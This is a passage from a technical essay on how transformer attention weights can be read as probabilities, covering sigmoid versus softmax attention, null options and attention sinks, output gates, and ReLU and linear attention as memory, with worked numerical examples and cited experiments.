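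A simple joint model centres the query on the sum of the keys of all relevant tokens. Suppose the only tokens are "chicken" and "road", each with a key of 2 and the same prior odds of relevance as before, 7.4 to 1, and the query is 1. If both are relevant, the centre is 4, which makes a query of 1 very unlikely. Weighing the four possible combinations gives each token a 0.5 probability of being relevant, compared with 0.881 when each is tested separately. The probability that both are relevant is 0.060, whereas the separate tests give 0.776. Explaining away therefore changes the individual probabilities as well as those of the combinations, and so changes the output of the head.

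In this model, the log-probability of a pair of tokens i and j contains an extra term, −(kᵢ · kⱼ)/√d. If the two keys are perpendicular, the term is zero and the separate tests are correct. If they are similar, the term is negative and the tokens compete. In the most extreme case, a word occurs twice with the same key. If the key has 64 components, the term is then typically −8, which makes the pair about 3,000 times less probable than independence implies. "Chicken" and "duck" probably have similar keys too, since both have to match the query for "they", so the model would make them compete just when we want both.

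One way to keep the posteriors independent is to use what Hinton and colleagues call a complementary prior, whose correlations exactly cancel those that the evidence creates. This is why the posterior splits into separate sigmoids in restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of network with one layer of hidden yes-or-no units. A complementary prior also works for attention, but in the two-token example it would have to give a probability of 0.995 to both tokens being relevant before the model uses the query. There is little reason to choose such a prior except that it produces the right formula, and the same is true of the prior in favour of long keys that Chedid needs for the softmax.

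Changing what counts as evidence works better. Suppose we take the query as given, and treat each token's key as a draw from a Gaussian centred on the query if the token is relevant and on zero if it isn't. Each key then bears only on its own token, so independent priors do lead to independent posteriors:

log-odds = sⱼ − ‖q‖² / 2√d + log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The length term now depends only on the query, so it is the same for every token. If we also assume that exactly one token is relevant and that all tokens have the same prior, this term cancels and the posterior is the softmax of the scores, whatever the lengths of the keys. So this model also avoids the odd prior that Chedid's derivation of the softmax requires.

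It has two weaknesses of its own. The bias should vary with the length of the query, unless the model gives all queries the same length, and the keys must be independent of each other once we know which tokens are relevant. In a transformer they hardly are, because after the first layer the vectors of neighbouring words contain information about each other. We can instead define each variable's probability directly as its sigmoid weight, as Chedid does, but then the weights don't follow from any account of the evidence.

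*Attention that does not Explain Away* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in a different sense. It calls a token explained away if the weights it receives from all queries add up to less than 10⁻⁸. This happened to most inputs in a small softmax model that answers questions about images. The paper's remedy normalizes the weights first across queries for each token and then across tokens for each query, which guarantees each of the n tokens a combined weight of at least 1/n. This addresses tokens that no query uses, whereas the difficulty for the independent reading arises within a single query.

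### Softmax as independent variables with exactly one success

If we treat each token's relevance as an independent yes-or-no variable and then learn that exactly one token is relevant, the probabilities become the softmax weights.

To see this, write pⱼ for the sigmoid weight of token j. The probability that j is relevant and no other token is equals pⱼ multiplied by (1 − pᵢ) for every other token i. We can rewrite this as

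P(only j) = pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The product on the right is the same for every j, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over all tokens. What remains is each token's odds divided by the sum of the odds. Since pⱼ is the sigmoid of sⱼ + b, its odds are exp(sⱼ + b), and the factor exp(b) cancels as well:

P(only j | exactly one) = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

*Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) writes the exclusive reading this way, as a posterior over binary variables of which exactly one is 1. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general method, which is to choose a set of allowed selections and make the probability of each proportional to the exponential of its total score. This gives softmax if only single tokens are allowed. If every selection is allowed, the variables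 become independent and the weights are sigmoids with b = 0. In Singh and Buckley's graph model, allowing every selection corresponds to giving the same prior to all eight sets of edges, instead of only to the three single edges.

In the running example with b = 0, if each token's relevance is independent, the probability is 0.01 that no token is relevant, 0.19 that exactly one is, and 0.80 that two or more are. Conditioning on exactly one relevant token therefore discards about four fifths of the probability, most of it from the case where "chicken" and "road" are both relevant.

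Conditioning on exactly one token being relevant discards all other cases. The total probability of those cases depends on the bias, although the softmax weights don't. With b = −log 3, exactly one token is relevant with probability 0.40. With three scores of −4 and no bias, that probability is 0.05, and in nearly all the remaining cases no token is relevant. We can calculate the softmax weights from the sigmoid weights but not the other way round, because conditioning removes the overall level of the scores. Softmax training also leaves that level undetermined, so we can't apply the sigmoid function to a trained softmax model's scores and treat the results as separate probabilities of relevance.

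We can also condition on any fixed number of successes, which gives what statisticians call the conditional Bernoulli distribution. *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum* (Heng, Jacob and Ju, 2020) studies this general case. *Collaborative Navigation and Exploration with β-Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the distribution to select exactly m locations from a set of candidates, and shows that the common factor cancels there too, so the probability of a selection is proportional to the product of its members' odds. With exactly two relevant tokens, the weights in the running example are 0.982, 0.982 and 0.035, and they sum to 2.

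Fixing the number of successes would suit "they" better than either softmax or independent variables, if the head could determine in advance that two tokens are needed. It also makes the computation harder. Heng and colleagues report that drawing an exact sample takes computation proportional to the number of candidates times the number of successes. They analyse a faster method that repeatedly proposes swapping a selected item for an unselected one and accepts according to the ratio of their odds. A bias shared by all the items cancels in that ratio, as it does in softmax. If we condition on at most one success instead, we get a softmax with a null option.

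### When relevance is rare

With b = −log n, the sigmoid weight is exp(s)/(exp(s) + n), which is almost the same as exp(s)/n when exp(s) is much smaller than n. The sigmoid weight is lower than exp(s)/n by a fraction equal to the weight itself, so a weight of 0.035 is 3.5% below the approximation. The table compares the two for 4,096 tokens.

| Score | exp(score)/n | Sigmoid, b = −log n |
|---|---|---|
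| 0 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.728 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 5.38 | 0.843 |

A softmax weight is also exp(s)/n, but divided by the average of exp(s) over all tokens. So when every token is unlikely to be relevant, a sigmoid head returns roughly that average times the output of a softmax head with the same scores. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average is about 1.65.

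Ramapuram and colleagues show that, as the text gets longer, the sigmoid output approaches the average over tokens of exp(score) times the value, which stays finite. They suggest this is also why dividing by the number of tokens n, as Wortsman and colleagues did for ReLU attention, works in practice.

The approximation fails for tokens with high scores, which matter most in a head that responds to something specific. Even so, softmax and sigmoid can give such a token almost the same weight. If one token has a score of 12 and the other 4,095 have a score of 0, both give the first token a weight of 0.975, because softmax divides exp(12) by exp(12) + 4,095 and sigmoid divides it by exp(12) + 4,096. The other tokens get a total weight of 0.025 under softmax but almost 1 under sigmoid, about as much as the high-scoring token.

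Softmax and sigmoid also differ when the background scores are low. Suppose one token scores 4 and the remaining 4,095 score −4. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.42 and sigmoid gives it 0.013, because the softmax denominator includes the other tokens' scores, while sigmoid replaces them with a constant fixed in advance. On the exclusive reading, one of the tokens has to be the source, and this one is by far the best candidate. On the independent reading, the token started with odds of 1 to 4,096 and its score of 4 multiplied them by about 55, so it is still probably irrelevant.

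### An early test in translation

Kim and colleagues compared softmax, sigmoid and chain-structured attention in one experiment. Their models translated Japanese into English using recurrent networks, which read a sentence one element at a time. For each English word, the model used attention to weigh the positions in the Japanese sentence. They trained the models on 500,000 sentence pairs, once with the Japanese divided into characters and once into words. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

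| Japanese input | Softmax | Sigmoid | Chain-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 12.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| Words | 14.1 | 13.8 | 14.3 |

The pattern fits the two readings. Sigmoid did better than softmax when the input was Japanese characters, several of which often correspond to one English word. Softmax did better when the input was Japanese words, since an English word more often corresponds to just one of them. The attention patterns that Kim and colleagues show for one sentence also fit, with softmax concentrating on one character while the other two methods spread their weight over neighbouring characters. The chain model was best on both inputs, which suggests that assuming independence also hurt performance on characters. Relevant characters come in runs, and a model with a parameter for neighbours can learn this.

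The test is weak evidence about sigmoid attention. Kim and colleagues think the chain model's 0.5-point lead over sigmoid on words is unlikely to be statistically significant, and the gaps between sigmoid and softmax are no larger, at 0.5 and 0.3 points. The sigmoid version also had no bias to correct for sentence length. The result is mainly of historical interest, since these models are much smaller than current ones and are not transformers.

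The successful chain model also didn't quite use the expected sum. When Kim and colleagues used the plain probabilities as weights, the probabilities quickly moved to extreme values during training. They tried penalizing large scores and starting from a trained sigmoid model, but it worked best to divide the probabilities by their sum and multiply by 2, so that the weights always added up to 2. They note that the output is then no longer the expected sum of the relevant tokens. If three characters are certainly relevant and the rest certainly irrelevant, each of the three gets a weight of two thirds instead of 1.

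*A Boltzmann-machine-enhanced Transformer For DNA Sequence Classification* (2026) also uses yes-or-no variables for the connections between positions, but defines the output as the average of the selected values rather than their sum. The number of selected positions therefore doesn't affect the size of the output, except through a small constant that prevents division by zero.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Transformer Accelerator for Accurate Outdoor Localization* describes normalization as restoring a probabilistic interpretation to sigmoid attention, the opposite of Kim and colleagues' view. Both can be right because they concern different probabilities. Suppose we repeatedly draw a set of relevant tokens and pool all the selected tokens. In the running example, "chicken" would make up 46.8% of the pool, "road" 46.8% and "because" 6.3%, which are the sigmoid weights divided by their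 sum. To find the probability that each token is the source if there is only one, we instead keep only the draws with a single token. The share of "because" then falls to 0.9%, its softmax weight.

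## When no token is relevant: null options, gates and attention sinks

A head that links pronouns to nouns is useful at "it", but a transformer runs every head at every position, and at "cross" or "the" there is no noun to find. Softmax still gives the available tokens a total weight of 1 at those positions. The independent reading handles this case, because all the sigmoid weights can be small at once, but it also allows any number of tokens to be relevant. The assumption that at most one token is relevant lies between the two readings.

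### Softmax with one more outcome

Conditioning independent yes-or-no variables on exactly one success gives softmax. Conditioning on at most one success adds a single outcome, in which no token is relevant. Take the sigmoid weights with b = 0 as the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The probability that no token is relevant is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ). The probability that only token j is relevant is the same product multiplied by the odds of j, which are exp(sⱼ). When we divide by the sum over all n + 1 outcomes, the product cancels:

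P(only j | at most one) = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

P(none | at most one) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

In the running example, with scores of 2, 2 and −2, "chicken" and "road" get weights of 0.464 each, "because" gets 0.009, and the null option gets 0.063. Under sigmoid attention, "chicken" gets 0.881. Its weight is lower here because, if relevance is independent for each token, the probability that at most one token is relevant is only 0.20. With three scores of −4, that probability is 0.999, so each token's weight is almost the same as under sigmoid attention. If only one token is available, the formula is the sigmoid function.

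Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed the same formula without deriving it from yes-or-no variables. Miller argued that softmax suits a forced choice between alternatives, whereas a head adds an optional annotation to a token's vector and should be able to add nothing. The 1 in the denominator acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. If every score becomes very negative, all the weights approach zero, but the ratio between any two tokens' weights is the same as under softmax. Miller was mainly concerned with the extremely large activations that make transformers hard to store with fewer bits per number, and was almost certain that the change would solve this problem, but the essay reports no experiments.

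A null option with a score of 0 gets little weight in a long text. If 4,096 tokens all score 0, it gets 1/4,097 of the weight, the same as each token. Including a bias b in the derivation replaces the 1 with exp(−b), so the null option's score becomes −b. With b = −log n, its score is log n, and it gets half the weight when all n tokens score 0, however long the text is.

Assuming at most one source also avoids having to explain one query by several tokens. Suppose the query comes from a Gaussian centred on the source's key, or on zero if there is no source. Bayes' rule then gives Miller's formula if the terms for priors and key lengths cancel. As with the separate tests, they don't cancel in the one-dimensional example if the priors are equal, so "chicken", "road" and the null option get 0.331 each. Lowering the null option to 0.063 again requires prior odds of 7.4 to 1, this time in favour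 of each token over the null option.

### Why a sink term is a gate

A model can also learn the null option's score, c. The softmax denominator then contains an extra exp(c), called a sink term. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) that adding a sink term is the same as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by a sigmoid gate.

The proof takes two steps. Let Z be the ordinary softmax denominator, exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ). The weight with the sink term splits into two factors:

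exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(c)) = [exp(sⱼ) / Z] × [Z / (Z + exp(c))]

The factor on the left is the softmax weight. Dividing the top and bottom of the other factor by Z turns it into

1 / (1 + exp(c) / Z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log Z − c)))

which is the sigmoid function of log Z − c. With c = 0, log Z is 2.70 in the running example, so the gate is 0.937, and 0.937 times the softmax weight of 0.495 is 0.464. With three scores of −4, the gate is 0.052.

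The gate is the posterior probability that some token is the source, and the softmax weight is the posterior probability that token j is the source, given that there is one. Their product is the posterior probability that token j is the source. A sink term therefore restores part of the information that softmax discards, the general level of the scores.

That level depends on a sum over tokens, however, so a single token with a score of 8.3 gives about the same log Z as 4,096 tokens with a score of 0. Gollapudi and colleagues describe the gate as closing when many tokens contribute small amounts, but enough small contributions can keep it open unless c grows with the length of the text.

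The gate also multiplies every token's weight by the same number, so it can't help a head that has found the right token among too many wrong ones. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the document that answers a question from thousands of documents in its context. With about 8,600 documents from the Natural Questions dataset, its first answer was correct for 0.2% of questions. Training with a sink term raised this to 1.5%, while multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents raised it to 30.3%. The sink terms were off during testing, but switching them on made hardly any difference in a check on another dataset (2.8% correct instead of 2.5% with 10,000 documents). A null option is meant for cases where nothing is relevant, but in this task a relevant document always exists.

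### The first token as a null option

Ordinary softmax has no sink term, but one of the tokens can have the same effect. If a token has a score of c and a value vector of zeros, it adds exp(c) to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the head's output is exactly what it would be with a sink term. The only difference is that c comes from a query and a key, so it can vary with the query.

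Attention sinks come close to being null options. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that in Meta's language model LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its scores are high. The first token is a convenient place for a null option because every later position can attend to it. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its vectors don't depend on the rest of the text.

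Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token's attention weight, averaged over the positions of a 64-token text, is above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink, as do 77% of those in the older GPT2-XL. In LLaMA3-8B, 91% of heads still have one when the text is made of random tokens, so the sink does not depend on what the first token means.

To find out what produces sinks, they trained a series of small models on 5 billion tokens of text. The models had 10 layers with 8 heads each and about 60 million parameters, leaving aside those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The standard softmax model had sinks in 18% of its heads and a validation loss of 3.73. (The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.)

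In one variant, each head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, which is an explicit null option. The sink on the first token disappeared, and 73% of heads gave the extra key an average weight above 0.3. The loss was 3.72. A control with an extra learned value vector but no key still had sinks on the first token in 17.5% of its heads.

They then replaced the zeros with fixed vectors of increasing length. With a vector of length 20 along one component, only 1.5% of heads still had a sink on the additional key, while 26% had one on the first token. The loss hardly changed. So the models used the additional key as long as it contributed little to the output, and otherwise developed a sink on the first token again. This is the most direct evidence that a sink serves as a null option, because the only thing that changed was how much the additional key contributed to the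 output.

The jump from 18% to 73% also suggests that the first token is an imperfect substitute for the additional key. The first token's keys and values come from one vector that must also represent the token itself, whereas the additional key has no other use. But the additional key improved the loss by only 0.01, so these small models gained little from it.

### Removing the forced total

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to one, removing that constraint should make them disappear. Gu and colleagues tested this by changing the weighting rule in the same small models. In the table, elu(s) + 1 is the function that Katharopoulos and colleagues used for φ, applied to the score itself.

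| Weighting rule | Divided by the sum | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid of the score | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid of the score | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| elu(s) + 1 | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| Linear, φ(q) · φ(k) | Yes | 53.65% | 4.19 |
| Linear, raw score | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |
| Linear, q and k through a small network | Partly | 0.19% | 3.85 |
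| Linear, q and k through a small network | No | 0.74% | 3.91 |

A threshold of 0.3 is not very informative when the weights can add up to 50 or to 0.05. Gu and colleagues therefore measured sinks in unnormalized attention with a proxy, the first token's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. They used absolute values where weights could be negative. The model itself still ran on the original weights.

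The two sigmoid models are the most informative comparison because they apply the same function to the scores and differ only in whether the head divides by the total. The one that divides has sinks in more heads than the softmax model does, so the exponential function in softmax is not the cause. The model in the row marked "Partly" divides by the absolute value of the sum or by 1, whichever is larger. Its weights can be negative and need not add up to one, and it has almost no sinks, like the sigmoid model without division.

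The proxy discards the total mass, so we can't use it to tell whether a sigmoid head gives every token a low weight where a softmax head would use its sink. The 0.44% figure means only that the first token rarely has a large share of the total. Small differences in loss are also hard to interpret at this size. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention had a slightly higher loss than softmax (3.10 against 3.07), while the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%.

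### A task that requires a sink

These experiments show that training usually produces sinks under softmax, but not whether softmax models need them to work as well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models do need sinks for at least one kind of task.

The task is a simplified version of what some heads do in real models. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening marker, a fixed token at the start of the text. Each text in the task consists of an opening marker, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens. At the trigger, the model must return the average of the vectors of all tokens so far, excluding the opening marker. If the trigger is the eighth token, this is the average of seven vectors. At every other position, the model must return zero.

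The theorem assumes that each token's vector shows whether the token is the opening marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The vector's other components are zero for the opening marker, and for all other tokens they are random numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The model consists only of attention, and its error is the largest it makes on any text at any position. Under these assumptions, as the error of a single-layer model approaches zero, the weight on the opening marker must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, for all but an arbitrarily small fraction of texts.

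The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token a noticeable weight at a position where the output should be zero. The token's value vector must then be almost zero. (Contributions from several tokens can't reliably cancel, because the model must also be right on shorter texts that contain only some of them.) But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it has to average these tokens. If two different tokens both have value vectors near zero, replacing one with the other barely changes the output at the trigger, although the correct average changes. The head therefore can't make both outputs correct. The weight has to go to a token whose content is never part of the answer, and the opening marker is the only such token.

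ReLU attention solves the task exactly without a sink. Ran-Milo chooses queries and keys so that, at the trigger, every token except the opening marker has the same positive score, and all scores are zero at every other position. Dividing the weights by the number of tokens after the opening marker then gives the average at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

Trained models behaved as the theorem predicts. Ran-Milo used texts of 16 tokens and tested one-layer models on 1,000 examples with the trigger at position 8. The softmax model put nearly all its weight on the opening marker at every position except the trigger's, and the ReLU model put almost none on it. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink while others did. ReLU models with two and four layers had no sinks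 in any head.

The proof covers any rule that keeps the total weight above some positive constant, as long as adding a token never raises the weights of the others. Under that condition, the task would still need a sink if the weights had to add up to at least 0.1 rather than exactly 1. The proof does not cover softmax with a null option or sigmoid attention, because their total weight can approach zero. The theorem therefore depends on the requirement that some token must receive weight.

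It is less clear how much of a real model's work resembles this task. A head in a language model rarely has to return exactly zero, because later layers can compensate for a small unwanted output. The theorem also omits the feed-forward layers that real transformers place between attention layers.

### Gates after the weighted sum

A head can also produce a near-zero output if the model scales the output after computing the weighted sum. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this design at a much larger scale than the experiments above. The model multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix and applies the sigmoid function, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each component of the head's output. It then multiplies each component by its number.

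Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants of gated softmax attention in models with up to 15 billion parameters, using a dataset of 3.5 trillion tokens. A separate sigmoid gate for each head, placed after the weighted sum, consistently improved performance. They also found no attention sink in models with this gate. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) report in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

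A sink term compares the scores with a threshold, so it takes into account how well the context matched the query. The output gate uses only the current token's vector, before the head has compared its query with any key. We could read the gate as indicating whether the head is needed for this token, and the sink term as indicating whether any key matched the query. The output gate would be enough for Ran-Milo's task, because the trigger is the current token itself. For a pronoun with no matching noun, a sink term has the relevant information, but the output gate may not unless an earlier layer has supplied it.

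An output gate can switch a whole head off, but it can also reduce some components and leave others alone. Kim, Shin and Park measured how much the gate weakened different patterns in the outputs of a gated model with about 1 billion parameters. In patterns closely aligned with the sink, 74% of the standardized variance remained after the gate, compared with 94.5% in weakly aligned ones. When they replaced the gate's separate values with their average, the figures were 95.7% and 99%, so most of the difference came from treating components differently. Qiu and colleagues attribute the performance gains from gating partly to the gate's non-linearity and partly to its sparsity, meaning that most gate values are close to zero. Therefore, not all of the improvement is evidence that a null option helps.

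Attention sinks disappear in models with gating, even though their softmax weights still sum to one. This means that the fixed sum does not produce sinks by itself. It produces them when a head has no other way to produce a small output.

Both mechanisms are now part of released language models. Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen team at Alibaba, which developed the output gate, uses it in its Qwen3-Next models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a learned sink term. Gollapudi and colleagues, who modelled their own sink term on it, describe it as a null-attention mechanism that absorbs unused softmax weight, citing the gpt-oss model card.

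### Explanations from variance and gradients

Other researchers explain sinks by how signals spread through a network, without assuming that a head needs a null option. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Its output is its own value vector, while later tokens get averages over several vectors. Averaging reduces variance (the mean of 100 independent numbers has a hundredth of the variance of one of them), so the first token's output has unusually high variance. In Llama-2-7B, Li, Jiang and colleagues trace how a few neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to this high variance and produce a huge activation in a handful of components. These components then dominate the first token's key and give it high scores with most queries.

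Two interventions on Llama-2-7B support this account. When Li and colleagues prevented the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, it became a sink. It also became one when they amplified the difference between its attention output and the average output, but not when they just made the output longer. These results are good evidence about where a sink forms, but weaker evidence about why so many heads keep giving it most of their weight throughout training. Li and colleagues present their account as complementary to the idea that sinks let heads do nothing.

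Li and colleagues also trained three versions of a model with 152 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. One used softmax, one used sigmoid attention without normalization, and one used softmax followed by head-wise RMSNorm, which rescales each head's output to a standard size. Both alternatives suppressed the sinks. Sigmoid attention, whose formula had no bias to correct for the length of the text, learned more slowly than softmax and ended with a worse validation loss. They attribute the slower learning to instability. Head-wise normalization did better than softmax, with an average loss of 2.742 against 2.781 over four runs.

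The null-option account can explain why the normalized model has no sinks even though its weights still sum to one, because rescaling makes a null option useless. If a head puts 99% of its weight on a token with a value vector of zeros, its output shrinks to a hundredth, and the normalization scales it back up. The head can't keep its output small, so it gains nothing from a sink. Both accounts therefore predict the absence of sinks. The better loss does count against the null-option account. If it were important for heads to contribute nothing at many positions, taking that ability away should have made the model worse. Perhaps the benefits of stable signals outweighed the harm, or perhaps this ability matters little in models of this size.

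Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, study how gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each vector, flow backwards through the network. If many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients flow back to it. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times as large as at other early tokens. They conclude that the huge activations at the first token keep the large gradients caused by the sink under control, because the normalization before each layer passes back a smaller gradient when its input is large.

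To test it, they applied a change that greatly shrinks short value vectors and the gradients flowing back through them, but hardly affects long ones. The huge activations became much smaller, while the sinks remained and even grew slightly stronger in several layers. Changing only the gradients had a similar effect on the activations and also left substantial sinks.

This result fits the null-option account well. Shortening the first token's already short value vector makes that token a better null option, which might explain why some sinks became stronger. The result is harder to reconcile with a causal chain in which huge activations produce the sink. However, Chen and colleagues measured the size of the activations and not how far a few components dominate them, and Li and colleagues' explanation depends on the latter. Huge activations were also absent from Gu and colleagues' models with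 an explicit null option, although most heads still gave the null option much of their weight.

The variance account gives a plausible reason for the sink's position, and the gradient account explains a side effect. Neither predicts that the sink will move to an added key when that key's value vector is zero and move back when it isn't, as a null option would.

### At least one source and at most one source

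Under the exclusive reading, exactly one token is the source. Attention sinks are evidence against the part of this claim that says there is always a source. If a sink's weight were the probability that it is the source, the first token of almost any text would be the most probable source for most heads in LLaMA3-8B, even when the text consists of random tokens. It is far more plausible that these heads often have no source.

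Attention sinks are not evidence against the claim that at most one token is relevant. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the additional key relaxed only the requirement that some real token receive weight, and this removed the sink from the first token. Sigmoid attention relaxes both that requirement and the claim of at most one, so the absence of sinks there does not show that several tokens were relevant together. Adding a null option to softmax does not help a head that needs both birds for "they".

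We can therefore keep a weaker form of the exclusive reading if we treat the sink as the answer "none". Suppose a head gives the first token 0.90, "chicken" 0.08 and "road" 0.02. On this reading, probably no token is relevant at this position, but if one is, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "chicken". This reading is reasonable only if the first token's value vector contributes almost nothing, which we have to check separately for each head because the weights don't show it.

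In a model with output gates, the gate would have to give the probability that there is a source, and the softmax weights would apply only if there is one. When the gate is nearly closed, the weights barely affect the output, so training does little to make them accurate. A weight of 0.8 on "chicken" behind a gate of 0.01 may just reflect how the head behaves elsewhere.

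## ReLU, linear and thresholded weights: relevance without probabilities

A feed-forward layer multiplies its inputs by trained numbers that nobody interprets as probabilities. We can treat attention weights the same way, although a head computes new ones for every query. If softmax only serves to keep the output at a steady scale, other rules that control the scale should work too. *Rethinking Attention* (2024) tested this with weights that are a scaled power of each score. These weights need not be positive or add up to one, but the models performed about as well as softmax models. The paper attributes the benefit of softmax to a limit on the overall size of the weights, and concludes that attention need not be a probability distribution.

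### Exact zeros and weights above one

The exact zeros of ReLU attention are a drawback in training. A small change to a negative score leaves the weight at zero, so the score receives no gradient to indicate whether the token should have had more weight. Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided ReLU in their function φ for this reason.

ReLU weights have no upper limit. If one of three tokens has a score of 30, its weight is 10 even after division by n. *Transformer Quality in Linear Time* (Hua, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses squared ReLU, so doubling a positive score quadruples the weight. Without any division, the running example's scores of 2, 2 and −2 become weights of 4, 4 and 0.

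Hua and colleagues' language models had about 105 million parameters and one attention head per layer. Each layer multiplied the head's output by a gate computed from the current token. Perplexity was 16.78 with squared ReLU and 17.04 with softmax. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 17 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. But each of the three changes they made to ordinary multi-head attention made it worse, so the result applies to squared ReLU together with the gate. They say the gate allows a simpler and weaker form of attention.

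Wortsman and colleagues compared ReLU with other functions in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. These included sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that gives slightly negative weights for some scores. They divided the weights by n to the power α and varied α from 0, which means no division, to 1. Accuracy was usually best with α close to 1, where no non-linear function was clearly the best and ReLU attention approached or matched softmax for the same amount of computation. Using the raw score as the weight lowered accuracy.

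It is unclear why dividing by n, the number of patches, helps. In a given vision model, every image has the same number of patches, so the division multiplies all the weights by one constant. The experiments therefore show that the scale of the weights matters, but they don't show that a weight should fall as a text gets longer.

### Reading weights as expected counts

A weight of 4 can't be a probability, but it can be an average count. Suppose the head adds each token's value a random number of times, and let Nⱼ be that number for token j. If the average of Nⱼ is wⱼ, then

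E[N₁v₁ + … + Nₙvₙ] = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

so the head's output is again an expected value. This works for any weights that are zero or positive, including ReLU and squared ReLU weights.

The count reading contains the exclusive reading as a special case. Suppose the tokens' counts are independent and follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for the number of rare events in a period, with average count wⱼ for token j. If we learn that the total count is exactly one, the probability that it came from token j is wⱼ divided by the sum of the weights. When wⱼ is exp(sⱼ), this is softmax. With ReLU weights in the running example, it is 0.5 for "chicken", 0.5 for "road" and 0 for "because".

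The weakness of the count reading is that any non-negative weight fits it, so it can't be wrong. Many different distributions of counts can also have the same average. A weight of 0.667 could belong to a token that the head adds once with probability 0.667 and otherwise leaves out, to one that it adds twice with probability one third and otherwise leaves out, or to one whose count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.667. The probability that the token contributes nothing is 0.333 in the first case, 0.667 in the second and 0.513 in the third. We can't determine which case is right from the weight or the output.

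Exact zeros are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, evidence lowers a hypothesis's probability to zero only if that evidence would be impossible if the hypothesis were true. The Gaussian models behind softmax and sigmoid attention never rule out a token, because a Gaussian gives every query a positive likelihood. To derive a ReLU weight of zero from evidence, we would need a model in which a poor match between query and key proves that the token is irrelevant.

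### Linear attention as a memory

When the raw score is the weight, there is an explanation of the weights that doesn't involve probability at all. It builds on the memory matrix that Schlag and colleagues derived for such a head. What the head adds to this matrix for each token is the outer product of its value and key, a grid containing every component of the value multiplied by every component of the key:

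M = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

(The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.) Multiplying M by the query returns each value multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces this kind of memory to work from the 1960s and 1970s.

Suppose, ignoring the division by √d, that "chicken" has the key (1, 0) and "road" has the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. A query of (1, 0), the same as the key of "chicken", returns v(chicken) + 0.6 v(road). The 0.6 is interference between the two stored items, not a probability that "road" is the source. It would be zero if the keys were perpendicular.

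At most 64 keys with 64 components can be perpendicular to each other, so a text with more than 64 tokens must produce some interference, which makes retrieving one particular token unreliable. Schlag and colleagues reduce this problem with the delta rule. Before storing a new key and value, the head reads what the memory already returns for that key, then writes only the difference between that result and the new value. A second number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token, sets how much of the difference to write.

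If the head stores "chicken" first, the key of "road" already returns 0.6 v(chicken). With a full correction, the head then writes v(road) − 0.6 v(chicken) under that key, so a query equal to the key of "road" returns exactly v(road). But a query of (0, 1), whose dot product with the key of "chicken" is zero, returns 0.8 v(road) − 0.48 v(chicken). The key of "road" has given "chicken" a negative weight, so the weights are no longer independent.

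In language models with 40 million parameters, the delta rule lowered test perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5, while softmax reached 34.1. These models used the positive function φ of Katharopoulos and colleagues, who require only that a similarity measure is never negative. The requirement matters because their formula divides by the sum of the similarities. Similarities of 2 and −2, for example, would sum to zero and leave the output undefined. The raw-score version doesn't divide, so its similarities can be positive or negative.

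### One step of gradient descent

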